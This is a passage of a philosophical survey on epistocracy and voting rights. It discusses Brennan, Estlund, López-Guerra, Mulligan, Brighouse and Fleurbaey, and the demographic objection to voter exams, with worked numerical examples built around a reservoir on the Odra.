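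But people's mistakes may not cancel out. If 52% of the uninformed voters in the first example vote for the worse candidate, that candidate leads among them by 39,200 votes, nearly twice as many as the informed voters can offset. Brennan and Mulligan both reject the miracle of aggregation for this reason. They cite research by Bryan Caplan, who found that voters make systematic mistakes about economics, and by Scott Althaus, who estimated that a fully informed public would have systematically different preferences. An electorate can choose well despite widespread ignorance, but a small shared bias can be enough to make it choose badly. The argument therefore depends less on how many people can name the three branches of government than on whether uninformed people tend to make the same mistakes.

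### Exams, lotteries and vetoes

An *epistocracy* is a system that gives more formal power to people judged more competent. Brennan's *Return of the Philosopher King?* lists several designs, including Mill's extra votes and a scheme for estimating how people would vote if they were informed.

Restricted suffrage gives the vote only to people who can show that they are competent, for example by passing an exam on basic social science and the candidates. Brennan would let anyone of any age take the exam. He admits that it would exclude some competent voters. For example, someone who knows nothing about the candidates may still vote well by following the advice of a clever and reasonable sister, and no exam would detect that. He also admits that a governing party could use the exam to exclude its opponents. Southern states in the United States used literacy tests in a similar way against black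 citizens. Brennan therefore suggests first trying restricted suffrage in one state with relatively little corruption, such as New Hampshire.

In *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery*, López-Guerra (2021) defends a lottery that would create competent voters instead of searching for them. Nobody has a vote by default. Before each election, a random draw selects a sample of citizens, who earn the vote by going through a process that teaches them about the options. For example, fifty randomly chosen professors of economics might score each candidate's economic proposals, and the participants would learn the scores.

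Brennan doubts that a few days of deliberation would be enough, since most undergraduates don't understand basic microeconomics after a whole semester. López-Guerra replies that voters need to know which policies are likely to work, but not why. Parents can make a competent decision about surgery on a child's brain tumour by consulting several neurologists, without becoming neurologists. This reply seems right about the effects of a policy, but it is less helpful when voters must decide how much loss to a village is acceptable, because an expert's score cannot settle that.

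The lottery also gives everyone the same chance of selection, so it doesn't mark anyone as a permanently inferior citizen. The sample should contain members of every large group, and Malcolm argues that politicians would therefore still have to consider all of them. The legal scholar Ilya Somin objects that whoever designed the training could skew it. López-Guerra accepts this, but answers that people could skew an exam just as easily. In *The enfranchisement lottery* (2011), he concluded that universal suffrage was better than the lottery on balance, because people are more likely to regard its elections as fair. But ten years later, he argued that no other way of allocating the vote had been shown to be better than the lottery.

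An expert veto would leave everyone's vote as it is. An elected body would pass laws as usual, and a second body, open only to competent people, could block them. Experts with a veto could have stopped a badly designed reservoir on the Odra, but they could not have ordered a good one. A veto therefore protects people from bad new laws but not from bad laws already in force.

### Measuring competence from voting records

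Mulligan would let everyone keep a vote but weight it by competence, using the log-odds that the voter is right. He rejects exams because nobody knows what to put on them. He would estimate each person's competence from her past votes, using a method called Q that Eyal Baharad and colleagues developed.

Other people's votes are evidence of how often someone votes correctly, even when we don't know which option was correct. If Smith votes for one candidate and 120 million other people all vote for the other, Smith was probably wrong. But if his candidate loses by a single vote, we learn almost nothing about his judgment.

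The procedure starts by giving every voter a provisional competence, such as 0.6. It uses these competences and the voting records to calculate how likely each option was to be correct in each past election. It then finds the competences that best fit those probabilities, so people who usually voted for the probable right answer get higher ones. It repeats the calculation with the new competences until they stop changing. The only assumption about the voters' overall quality is that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong.

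Mulligan illustrates this with a simulation of seven voters and eleven elections. We know each voter's competence, but the procedure uses only the votes.

| Voter | True competence | Estimated competence | Voting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.18 | −1.52 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
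| 7 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 4.60 |

The group chooses correctly in six of the eleven elections with equal votes and in all eleven with the estimated weights. The second result overstates how well the weights work, because the same elections both set the weights and test them. Voter 7 happened to be right every time, so the procedure overestimates her competence and gives her nearly half of the total weight. In another eleven elections, she would make about one mistake on average, and the group would usually make it with her. However, Mulligan cites larger simulations in which the method does better than equal votes, and its advantage grows with more voters and longer records.

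He presents the system as a modern version of Mill's, in which everyone has at least one vote. The comparison holds only if everyone's estimated competence is above one half. Voters 1, 2 and 3 have negative weights, so their support for a candidate counts against that candidate. Mill thought people had a right to feel insulted if the state counted their opinions for nothing, and counting their opinions negatively would be worse.

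The system also requires the state to keep a record of how each person votes. Mulligan would let only election officials see this record, and would keep the weights secret so that nobody could boast of having a higher one. Mill required openness, because he thought people would accept that others had more votes only if they could understand the reasons and see that they were just. Mulligan says he has "no idea" whether the system would produce better results in practice.

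A more serious difficulty is that Q can rate voters as incompetent because their interests conflict with the majority's. Suppose that seven voters live downstream and three live in the villages, and the two groups vote against each other on every question about the river. If everyone starts at 0.6, the first round raises the seven to about 0.84 and lowers the three to about 0.16, and later rounds move these figures towards 1 and 0. The villagers may understand the questions perfectly well, but the system would count them as wrong every time. Mulligan intends the method for decisions in which people share an aim and disagree only about how to achieve it, which probably excludes a dispute over whose village should make way for a reservoir. He leaves open how much of politics meets this condition.

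## Does better judgement give anyone a right to decide for others?

Even if a state could measure everyone's competence accurately, and nobody could rig the test, it would still need a reason to let the more competent people decide for the rest. A dietitian knows better than most of her neighbours what they should eat, but she has no right to plan their meals. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund asks anyone who claims power on the basis of knowledge, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy".

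The dietitian's neighbours can each eat what they like, but people in a river basin have to share one flood plan, so some of them will have to live with a decision they think is wrong, whoever makes it. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". Estlund therefore has to explain why being in the majority gives people a right to rule if being wise does not.

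In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund makes his own argument harder by granting that some people know better than others what the state should do, on moral as well as technical questions, and that they would act on this knowledge in good faith. He doesn't rely on the claim that unequal votes are insulting. He also doesn't think it is enough to reply, as Aristotle does, that even the wisest person decides better after talking to others, because the wise could listen to everyone and still be the only ones who vote.

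### Justifying power to the people under it

Estlund argues that nobody has legitimate power over others without a justification that every *qualified* point of view can accept. He adapts this requirement from John Rawls, who wrote of what "reasonable" citizens could accept. A qualified view may be mistaken, but not every objection can block an arrangement. For example, people can't block one because it doesn't make them king or because it gives too much power to the fairies.

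Suppose the Pope knows best what the law should be. A citizen who doubts this is mistaken, but she is neither crazy nor vicious, so the Pope's wisdom can't justify his power over her. Estlund thinks the same is true of any claim that some citizens are wiser than others, which he calls an invidious comparison. Even if everyone agrees that education improves judgement, people can reasonably doubt that the educated judge better overall, since they may differ from everyone else in other ways.

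This argument also rules out some claims on behalf of people with a lot at stake. Victims of injustice may have special insight into what justice requires, but Estlund thinks others can reasonably suspect that the harm has also distorted the victims' judgement. A villager on the Odra who wanted extra votes because she understood the situation best would therefore have no stronger a case than an engineer. She would do better to argue that she was about to lose her home, since that argument doesn't depend on her being wise. Even then, reasonable people disagree about the size of many stakes, and about whether a large stake calls for extra votes or only for compensation. Estlund's requirement would probably allow votes to be weighted by stakes only where the difference in stakes is obvious.

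The defence of the requirement is fairly thin. In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) presents it as an extension of religious toleration, and admits that he mostly defends it against objections instead of arguing for it directly. He also has no general account of which views are qualified. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund (2011) notes that the philosopher Gerald Gaus called the argument for the requirement "very modest". Caplan suspects that the requirement comes close to a circular defence of democracy. His suspicion has some merit, because anyone who judges case by case which objections qualify could admit the objections to epistocracy and dismiss the ones to democracy.

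Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, adds that the requirement doesn't rule out epistocracy in every society. Estlund thinks a Nazi's objections don't count. If nearly everyone in a country were a Nazi, the requirement would not stop the few decent citizens from ruling on the ground that they knew better.

One can reject the expert's claim to authority without relying on this requirement. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority could be justified only as a remedy for other people's unreliability, and that it fails as a remedy if people face very similar problems when they try to obey the expert. For example, someone who can't tell a good flood plan from a bad one may be no better at telling a good engineer from a bad one. Peter points out in *Political Authority and Expertise* that sufficiently robust expertise is often unavailable on complex political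 issues.

### Whose interests does a vote represent?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey have a different reason for refusing to weight votes by technical competence. They hold that knowing more gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. An engineer can judge whether a polder will hold back the water, but she may not understand what the villagers would lose, and she may not be inclined to protect them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would therefore leave her to persuade the voters.

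Extra votes help a person with a large stake to defend her own interests, but they would give an expert more power to decide how much everyone else's interests should count. This is a good objection to giving experts extra votes if votes mainly express interests. It is weaker if votes express judgements about the common good, as Mill thought they should.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that better judgement can justify greater influence when interests coincide. If ten lost hikers all want to reach the same hut, it may be acceptable to give more votes to the ones who can read a map. When interests diverge, they "tend to think" that better-informed people should exert their extra influence through discussion. Many political decisions lie somewhere between these cases. For example, everyone on the Odra wanted a reservoir that would not burst, but some people did not want it built at Nieboczowy.

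One response would be to let citizens choose the goals and experts choose the means. Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, doubt that this would work. If officials say they have done all they can towards a goal, citizens need expertise of their own to check. People also disagree about what is a goal and what is a means. Landa and Pevnick imagine that citizens tell their legislators to minimise the loss of innocent life, and the legislators respond by banning both handguns and abortion. Many citizens would object that their rights were not just a means to something else. The villagers could have made a similar complaint to a planner who treated the reservoir's site as a purely technical choice.

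### A minimum of competence

Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat moral competence, the ability to recognise and act on people's interests, as separate from stakes. If power should also vary with competence, each person's votes would be proportional to her stake and competence together. They reject this for most adults because competence is hard to measure fairly and because a publicly known low score would seriously hurt people.

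They make an exception for people below a publicly defensible minimum of competence, such as an age threshold. Such a person has power in proportion to her competence, and a trustee takes the rest of her share. Suppose a girl has a stake worth 10 votes and is half as competent as the threshold requires. She would cast 5 votes and her trustee would cast the other 5. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to account for her interests correctly, and can be a different person for different subjects.

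Someone who fails Brennan's exam for voters loses her vote and nobody casts it for her, but under the trustee scheme her interests would keep their full weight. Brighouse and Fleurbaey start from the principle that each person's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to that person's stakes. They then argue that respect and autonomy require people to represent themselves wherever they can.

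The hardest cases involve adults with serious cognitive disabilities, because excluding them can stigmatize them in a way that excluding children does not. The authors think exclusion is inevitable for people who cannot assess their own interests at all, but suspect that modern societies exclude many others unnecessarily.

A voter just above the threshold may defend her interests less well than a good trustee would, a drawback they seem willing to accept. If accurate representation were all that mattered, she should have a trustee too. So their case for treating everyone above the threshold alike depends heavily on the harm of publicly ranking people.

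### Unequal votes and people's status

Stake weights are hard to read as a ranking of people because they change between decisions. They could even change within one decision, since Brighouse and Fleurbaey would calculate them separately for every pair of options. A villager might have a weight of 3,600 in the choice between a polder and no polder, but 1 in the choice between two designs for its gates. In Mill's system, by contrast, a graduate has extra votes on every subject, so a labourer with one vote knows that the state always trusts his judgement less.

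Estlund also thinks that permanence makes unequal votes harder to justify. If different factions took turns at having extra votes, the arrangement might be equal over time, and it wouldn't depend on judging any faction wiser than another. But he considers permanence secondary, because even temporary extra votes require an answer to "why them and not me?" Landa and Pevnick support this point with the example of a country that tests everyone's IQ every four years and lets only the top tenth vote. The group in power could change after each test, but people who failed would have much the same complaint as under a permanent system.

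However, a person's competence weight could vary by issue. Lippert-Rasmussen describes a system in which judges' votes count for more on criminal justice and teachers' votes on education. Everyone might then have a heavy vote on some issues and a light one on others. In practice, many people have no recognised expertise, so their votes would probably be light on every issue. By contrast, everyone has interests, although some people have more at stake than others across many decisions.

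Stake weights could also carry a stigma. If the worse off had heavier votes, as under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's priority rule, a heavy vote might reveal that someone was poor. That could be humiliating, but it would not imply that she was unfit to judge. The objection about status is therefore stronger against competence weights than against stake weights, and strongest against a single weight that applies to every decision.

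### Is the requirement too strong?

Brennan accepts that restricting the vote is unjust but thinks universal suffrage is worse. In passages Landa and Pevnick quote, he compares restricted suffrage to voting-age laws, which rest on a distinction people accept in the abstract but dispute in practice. He compares universal suffrage to enforcing every jury's verdict, even when we know the jury was incompetent. On this view, the right to a competent decision outweighs the objection that people can reasonably dispute who is competent.

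The comparison with voting age makes restricted suffrage look milder than it is, because nearly every child eventually gets the vote, while an adult who fails the exam may never get it. Brennan also assumes that we can weigh one injustice against the other. Estlund regards acceptability as a condition that any system must meet, so a gain in competence could not make up for failing it. Even if people have a right to competent government, it doesn't follow that taking votes away is the way to provide it.

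In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan argues instead that no political system could meet the requirement as Estlund applies it. If reasonable people can suspect that educated voters have hidden biases, they can suspect the same of the whole electorate. Mulligan proposes that an objection to one political system is sound only if it doesn't also defeat every other plausible system, a standard that Estlund's objection fails.

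Estlund replies that majority rule doesn't single anyone out, so its defenders have to justify the system but don't have to explain why some citizens have more votes than others. If extra votes can't be justified, he thinks the default is to do without them. Mulligan answers that if every use of power needs a justification, the default should be no government at all.

Estlund seems right that an epistocrat has more to justify, since she needs a reason for ranking people as well as a reason for coercing them. But Estlund also needs a reason for coercion, and he wants it to be that majority rule makes better decisions than choosing laws at random. He is not sure whether reasonable people could dispute this, given how majorities have treated minorities in the past. He then relies instead on a claim about how democracies would perform if voters cared more about the common good. Mulligan's argument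 therefore has force against a defence of existing democracies, but less against the idea that ranking citizens needs a special justification.

Mulligan sees three options: conclude that no government is legitimate, give up the requirement, or adopt a stricter standard for what makes an objection reasonable. He prefers a stricter standard, which would exclude biases that nobody can test for or even name, but he hasn't yet fully defined it.

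### Elected representatives

Every country with a parliament already gives a few people far more formal power than the rest. Landa and Pevnick argue that this is a form of epistocracy, and that a well-designed version can be justified even to someone who accepts Estlund's objections. They describe two ways elections could put competent people in charge.

The first is that holding office gives people reasons to judge better. A representative's vote is much more likely to decide the result than an ordinary citizen's, so she has more reason to study the question. If everyone else voted by tossing a coin, a member of a legislature of 101 would cast the deciding vote about 8% of the time, and one of 2.5 million voters about 0.05% of the time. Greater power also increases the temptation to abuse it, so the representative must face voters who can remove her. These incentives would work even if all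 citizens were equally competent to begin with, so nobody would have to accept that the representative was wiser than anyone else before she took office.

The second is that voters can select better people over time by keeping representatives who do well and replacing those who do badly. This involves judging who is more competent, but voters make that judgement themselves, anyone may stand, and they can correct a mistake at the next election. If the people in office share a harmful bias, voters who notice the results can choose someone else.

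Landa and Pevnick think this requires fairly little of voters, who can see that the economy is doing badly without knowing how to fix it. Voters may not even need to pay much attention, because officials have a reason to behave well if a free press makes their failures easy to discover.

Landa and Pevnick's argument is less reassuring about rare disasters and small minorities. Flood protection may go untested for decades, and the politicians who refused to pay for it may have retired by then. Representatives who answer to 2.5 million people downstream have little electoral reason to care about 700 villagers. Landa and Pevnick acknowledge that a majority might ignore its representatives' bias against a minority, but reply that direct votes would be no better. That is a fair answer to supporters of referendums, but not to people who want the minority's votes to count for more.

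They also accept that many existing democracies fall well short of their model. But if a country could come close to it, Brennan's right to competent government would be a much weaker reason for excluding voters. The model gives competent people more power without giving anyone extra votes in elections. Estlund himself doubts he would want to reject the greater power of legislators and judges.

### When experts can't get the best result

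Lippert-Rasmussen argues separately that expertise does not imply authority. Experts and voters may be able to achieve different results, because people may cooperate less with a decision they had no part in. This argument applies even if everyone agrees on who the experts are, so it doesn't need Estlund's requirement.

Suppose the experts' favourite plan would produce a benefit of 100 if everyone cooperated, and the voters' favourite would produce 80. If people cooperate less when experts impose a plan, the experts' plan might produce only 60. It would then have been better to let the voters choose, even though the experts correctly picked the better plan.

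Lippert-Rasmussen points out that the argument works even if nobody is defiant. People may accept the experts' authority and want to help, yet be unable to bring themselves to make the same effort for a plan they did not help choose. This replies to the objection that the fault lies with the people who refuse to cooperate, though Lippert-Rasmussen concedes that full cooperation with the experts would be better still.

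How often this happens is an empirical question. The Odra project suggests that participation can win people over, since most of the villagers came to accept the move after years of meetings. But they had very little formal power, so consultation may sometimes be enough to get people to cooperate while experts keep the final decision. Lippert-Rasmussen claims only that the inference from expertise to authority sometimes fails, and leaves open how often epistocracy would be justified.

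### Training without a test

Giavazzi (2024), in *Political Equality and Epistemic Constraints on Voting*, tries to make a competence condition compatible with political equality. He would require everyone who wants to vote to attend training first, whatever their education. The training might include debates, practice votes and panels of politicians from different parties. Everyone who attended could vote without taking an exam.

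He argues that people who take part in a shared activity owe it to one another to do their part responsibly. His argument does not depend on elections having better results. In his example, several housemates choosing an energy supplier hold a few meetings to compare the options. One refuses to attend, and the others insist that he must come if he wants a say. They have not made themselves his superiors, because the same rule applies to everyone and he can follow it whenever he likes.

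Giavazzi thinks this avoids two common objections to competence conditions: that the state disrespects people by ranking citizens' abilities, and that it creates a permanent class of people without power. He rejects a final exam partly because it would make voters answer to officials or experts instead of to each other.

The drawback is that the training may not make voters competent, since someone could attend every session, learn nothing and vote as before. Giavazzi admits this risk, but it doesn't undermine his argument because he is not trying to get the best decisions. It would be a more serious problem for Brennan, because a badly governed citizen has the same complaint whether or not the voters attended a course.

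Training also takes time, which some people have less of. Giavazzi suggests paying people to attend, as ancient Athens paid citizens to attend the assembly. Without such support, a villager with two jobs might miss the training and lose her vote on whether her house should make way for a reservoir. She would have the same formal opportunity as everyone else, but her interests would go unrepresented unless someone else voted on her behalf.

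## The demographic objection to epistocracy and the replies

If votes were allocated by an exam, men would probably get more votes than women, and the rich more than the poor. Critics of epistocracy draw two conclusions from this, both called the demographic objection. The first is that giving some groups more than their share of the votes is unfair in itself, whatever the voters decide, and the second is that the decisions would be worse.

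Estlund distinguishes two objections to the literacy tests of the American South. Most people object that the tests were unfair to black citizens. He thinks one could also object that they damaged the electorate's judgement, because literacy was correlated with race. The second objection would hold even if the tests were fair and every voter sincerely tried to give everyone's interests their due weight.

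### Who would pass

YouGov's *Americans’ Election Knowledge* (2024) illustrates the gaps in political knowledge. The pollster asked 1,125 U.S. adult citizens which party controlled the House of Representatives.

| Group | Right | Wrong | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| Women | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| White | 68% | 15% | 17% |
| Black | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Hispanic | 51% | 20% | 30% |
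| Income under $50,000 | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| Income $50,000 to $100,000 | 70% | 16% | 14% |
| Income over $100,000 | 69% | 19% | 12% |

If this question were the whole exam, a white citizen would be 1.7 times as likely as a black citizen to qualify to vote. The survey included only 143 black respondents, so the figure for them could easily be off by eight percentage points or more.

Part of the gap between men and women arises because men are more willing to guess. Among people who answered, about 83% of men and 69% of women were right, which narrows the gap from 23 points to about 14. Pew Research Center's *When asked factual questions about politics, women in less engaged groups* also reports that women in these groups were more likely to say they weren't sure.

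Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, avoided this problem by making everyone answer. In 11 monthly surveys with about 15,000 participants in total, they showed people three true and three false news stories about the federal government and paid them for picking out the true ones. A panel of journalists had chosen the true stories as the most important of the month. From the answers, the researchers estimated how often someone would pick the true story from a typical pair of one true and one false. Men would do so 84% of the time and women 80%. The figures were 83% for white people and 78% for non-white people, and 84% for people with family incomes above $60,000 and 80% for those below.

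These gaps are small, but they add up. Older white men with degrees and higher incomes would pick the true story 89% of the time, and younger non-white women without either would do so 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, about 78% of the first group and 42% of the second would actually know it. However, the quizzes test whether people have heard the news, not how well they interpret it.

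*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* gives reasons to doubt that a better exam would narrow the gaps. Political scientists who worried about disadvantage designed the existing surveys and still found large differences. These differences exist partly because schools and workplaces give some people more chances to learn about politics. Richer people could also pay for coaching. Brennan accepts that an exam would favour advantaged groups, so his replies concern whether this matters.

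### Is unequal representation unfair in itself?

Brennan first replies that democracies have unrepresentative electorates too. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), a post on the blog 200 Proof Liberals adapted from his academic work, he points out that richer, employed and middle-aged people vote at higher rates than others, even where voting is compulsory. If fairness required the voters to match the population, every existing democracy would be unfair. A random draw of citizens would match the population better than an election's voters do. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, he concludes that concern for fair procedures does not lead to equal votes for all.

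This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a mismatch between voters and population is unjust in itself, but it is less convincing against someone who objects to the exclusion. A poor woman who usually stays at home on election day can still vote when a proposal threatens her, and politicians know this, whereas she could not vote if she had failed an exam. Brennan recognises the difference between legal power and actual influence, but in the objection he answers, only actual influence matters.

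Another complaint about fairness is that an exam would penalise people for disadvantages they did not choose. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* considers two replies. An epistocrat could say that unequal knowledge is unjust but that the knowledgeable should rule until everyone has caught up. Or she could say that only the quality of decisions matters, so it makes no difference who the voters are.

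The first answer has an incentive problem. After the abolition of slavery, an American legislator warned that a state with an educational test for voters might fail to educate the people it had freed. Those who already had the vote could keep their advantage by doing nothing, which takes much less selfishness than active obstruction. An age limit doesn't have this problem, because children grow up whatever the government does. The second answer also avoids the problem, but it works only if an epistocracy would make better decisions.

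### Do people vote for their own interests?

One reason to expect worse decisions is that the people who passed the exam might vote in their own interests. According to Estlund, this would do harm if they shared interests that other people lacked, as they might if most of them were rich. If their interests were a random sample of everyone's, even completely selfish voting would favour no particular group.

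Brennan replies that people mostly do not vote selfishly. The classic evidence comes from a 1981 study by Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet. According to Schaffner and Soler's *Pocketbook Voting in a Polarized Era* (2025), the study's main finding was that Americans' votes depended heavily on their view of the national economy and very little on their own finances.

More recent evidence is less favourable to him. People now tend to say that the economy is doing well when their own party holds the presidency, so their politics may shape their view of the economy rather than the reverse. Self-reported finances are also unreliable. When researchers in Sweden used official income records instead, they found that personal finances mattered as much as the national economy.

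Schaffner and Soler looked for the same effect in the 2020 and 2024 American elections, using large surveys and concrete signs of hardship, such as losing a job or being unable to cover a $400 emergency. Republicans who had taken a pay cut were almost 5 percentage points more likely to vote for Biden in 2020, and Democrats who had taken one were about 4 points less likely to vote for Harris in 2024. Among independents in 2024, lacking health insurance reduced support for Harris by about 6 points. Most other effects on party supporters were small or too uncertain to tell from zero, and independents were only 8% of likely voters.

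So hardship changes some votes, but not most. Even these changes may not be selfish, since someone who takes a pay cut might reasonably conclude that the government is managing the economy badly for everyone. Conversely, *No Man is an Island* (2011) warns against treating a vote based on the national economy as altruistic, because people may support what is good for the country as an indirect way of helping themselves.

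Evidence about elections may also not reveal self-interest in people's views on particular policies. ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest* challenges the usual view with surveys comparing people's demographic traits with their opinions on such policies. A voter might ignore her own finances when choosing a president but still oppose a tax on houses like hers.

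A theoretical argument supports Brennan. A single vote almost never changes the result, so a purely selfish person would have little reason to vote. Frankel (2025), in *Do Voters Pursue Their Economic Self-Interest?*, suggests that people vote from other motives, which may also determine whom they vote for. Some of these are public-spirited, such as wanting to be a good citizen. Others, such as supporting one's "team" or affirming a cultural identity, could bias an electorate as badly as selfishness.

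Estlund's objection is that people's race, class and gender bias their judgement even when they mean well. Brennan may well be right that most voters are not selfish, but Estlund had already assumed this for the sake of argument, so evidence about selfishness doesn't rebut the objection.

### Why knowledgeable people might not vote better

Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, argue that the problem extends well beyond race, class and gender. They first reconstruct the case for a voter exam. On this argument, knowledge makes a person more likely to vote correctly, meaning for the best option by whatever standard the epistocrat prefers. Knowledgeable people are therefore more likely to vote correctly than ignorant people. An exam would raise the share of knowledgeable people in the electorate, so the average voter would be more likely to vote correctly.

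Ingham and Wiens accept that knowledge helps and that an exam would select people who have it, but they deny that these people must therefore vote better than others. They compare knowledge to statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to patients already at high risk. For example, a drug might cut a group's risk from 20% to 15%, while people who don't take it have a risk of 8%. Someone who compared the two groups without knowing their initial risks might conclude that the drug was dangerous.

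The same can happen with an exam. Suppose an electorate has 40 advantaged and 60 disadvantaged voters. In the first group 80% pass the exam, in the second 20% do, and everyone who passes has the relevant knowledge. Without that knowledge, an advantaged voter has a 0.4 chance of voting correctly and a disadvantaged voter has a 0.6 chance. Knowledge raises these chances to 0.5 and 0.7.

| | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Everyone |
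|---|---|---|---|
| Number of voters | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Number who pass | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Expected correct votes from those who pass | 16 | 8.4 | 24.4 |
| Expected correct votes from those who fail | 3.2 | 28.8 | 32 |

Those who pass have an average chance of 24.4/44, or about 0.555, compared with 56.4/100, or 0.564, for the whole electorate. The exam therefore makes the average voter slightly worse, even though knowledge helps every person. It raises the share of knowledgeable voters from 44% to 100%, which adds 0.056 to the average. But it also raises the advantaged group's share of the electorate from 40% to about 73%, which lowers the average by about 0.065 because that group votes worse in this election.

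The comparison covers only the average voter, because Ingham and Wiens set aside how votes combine. If people voted independently and a coin flip settled ties, the full electorate would choose correctly about 90% of the time and the 44 who passed about 77% of the time. Most of that difference comes from the number of voters and would arise even if the two groups' averages were equal.

### Why would the advantaged vote worse?

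The example assumes that advantaged people are worse at choosing the right option, which may look like prejudice against them. Ingham and Wiens show several ways this could happen. They imagine an election in which Party A is the better choice and Party B has a history of encouraging racial division. Members of the racial majority are more likely to have been to university, and so to pass the exam.

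Majority voters might support Party B because they are prejudiced, which is the usual explanation. But minority voters might instead distrust Party B because of its history, vote against it whatever it now proposes, and happen to be right this year. Or they might be more likely to work in unionized workplaces, and support Party A because of its old links with the unions. In these last two cases, the people who pass the exam have no special fault. The people who fail it just happen to lean towards the better party, and at the next election the same leaning might make them vote for the worse one.

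People also differ in how much they want to learn. Those who study the candidates may be partisans who enjoy reading that they are right or want material for arguments. An exam about the candidates' positions would then select partisans, who might interpret what they learn with bias. This could happen even if everyone had the same opportunities. Gibbons (2025), in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, cites research finding that the best-informed people tend to be highly partisan and that partisans are more prone to biased reasoning. He adds that on some issues ignorant people are just as biased.

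It matters a good deal whether officials can observe the trait that causes the problem. Estlund considers correcting the electorate so that each race, class and gender has its proper share. In the example above, of those who passed, the state could give the vote to all 12 disadvantaged people and 8 advantaged people chosen at random. These 20 voters would have the same mix of groups as the population, and their average chance would be 0.62, above the original 0.564.

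Now suppose the 40 are committed partisans and the 60 have no firm views. The figures are the same, but nobody could make the correction, because no official record shows who is a partisan. Estlund goes further and imagines a trait nobody has thought of. Educated people might, for complicated reasons, be more sexually frustrated than others and therefore favour puritanical laws. He thinks it is enough that a citizen could reasonably suspect some such bias, because he requires power to be acceptable to every qualified point of view.

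### A sceptical conclusion

Ingham and Wiens endorse the objection outright, but they draw a weaker conclusion from it than either Brennan or Estlund considers. They claim that we have no reason to expect an epistocracy to make better decisions than a democracy, not that it would make worse ones. They say explicitly that this gives no reason to endorse universal suffrage.

They stop there because a small change to the example would change the result. If the advantaged voters' chances were 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0.4 and 0.5, those who passed would average about 0.59 and the whole electorate about 0.58, so the exam would help. To find out which case is closer to the truth, we would need to know which options were correct in many elections, and people disagree about that.

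Ingham and Wiens think this is enough to end serious discussion of voter exams, since nobody would want one except to get better decisions. Brennan might answer that his competence principle concerns people's rights and not average results. But a defendant tried by a prejudiced jury has just as strong a complaint if the jurors passed a test on the law. We can't tell whether an exam would satisfy the right to a competent electorate if we don't know whether it would produce one.

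An epistocrat could also define competence as whatever makes people vote correctly. Competent people would then vote better by definition, but nobody would know how to identify them. Ingham and Wiens argue that a serious proposal must name something the state can observe, such as an exam result or a degree.

They explain why their argument does not count against all reliance on experts. A skilled bridge engineer may differ from other people in class and gender, but these differences are unlikely to affect which of two designs she thinks will stand up. The main danger is a financial interest in one of the designs, which she can be required to declare. On the Odra, the engineers' backgrounds probably made little difference to their judgement of how much water the polder could hold, but could easily have affected whether they thought it justified the loss of a village.

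The argument is also compatible with Landa and Pevnick's defense of elected experts, provided that elections don't choose people who are worse than average to begin with.

### Designs that might escape

Finally, Brennan replies that some kinds of epistocracy avoid the objection. His blog post ranks eight systems by how much extra power they give to advantaged groups. The best is a system in which everyone votes and the government calculates what the same public would want if fully informed. The enfranchisement lottery is second, democracy with compulsory voting third, and democracy with voluntary voting fourth. Mill's plural voting is seventh, and restricted suffrage is last. Brennan therefore concedes that, on this measure, an exam for voters would do worse than existing democracies.

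The first system would correct for race, income and other recorded traits when estimating the effect of knowledge. Ingham and Wiens reply that this works only if the records include every trait that affects both knowledge and votes. If two people have the same age, race and income but only one follows politics, some unrecorded trait must explain the difference. It might be ambition or partisanship, which could also affect their votes.

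The lottery is less open to the demographic objection. If everyone it selects attends the training, the voters will be much like the rest of the population except that they know more. Ingham and Wiens accept that this version avoids their objection, though they wonder whether it is still an epistocracy. But Brennan describes a lottery in which people must also pass a test after the training, and a test can bring the bias back.

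Suppose the 100 voters in the example are such a sample, and that training brings 95% of the advantaged and 40% of the disadvantaged up to the pass mark. If all of them vote, their average chance of voting correctly rises from 0.564 to 0.582. If only those who pass can vote, the average rises only to 0.577, so excluding those who fail loses part of the training's benefit.

### Does democracy face the same objection?

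Gibbons argues that the same reasoning applies to democracy, because any good quality its defenders point to might come with a bad one that cancels it out. People may know their own interests well, which should help them vote correctly, but they may also be too ignorant to see which candidate would serve those interests. Less educated voters have biases of their own. A large and diverse electorate may have more ideas to draw on, but it may also be polarised.

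Gibbons says that if we lived in an epistocracy, we would have no more reason to expect better decisions from universal suffrage than we now have to expect them from requiring voters to pass an exam. Ingham and Wiens could accept this, since they never claimed otherwise, but Gibbons thinks it has consequences for actual reforms. Every democracy gives some power to experts, through institutions such as independent central banks and courts. The objection counts against making these institutions more democratic, or lowering the voting age, if the purpose is to get better decisions.

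Gibbons considers two replies. The first is that democracy is valuable in itself, so it doesn't need to make better decisions. He grants this for the sake of argument, but says a valuable procedure can still be the wrong choice if its results are bad enough. The second reply is that democracies have a long record of working fairly well, while epistocracies have hardly any record. He answers that some expert institutions do have a track record, and cites evidence that independent central banks deliver lower inflation and steadier growth. He admits this evidence does little to support bolder proposals such as voter exams.

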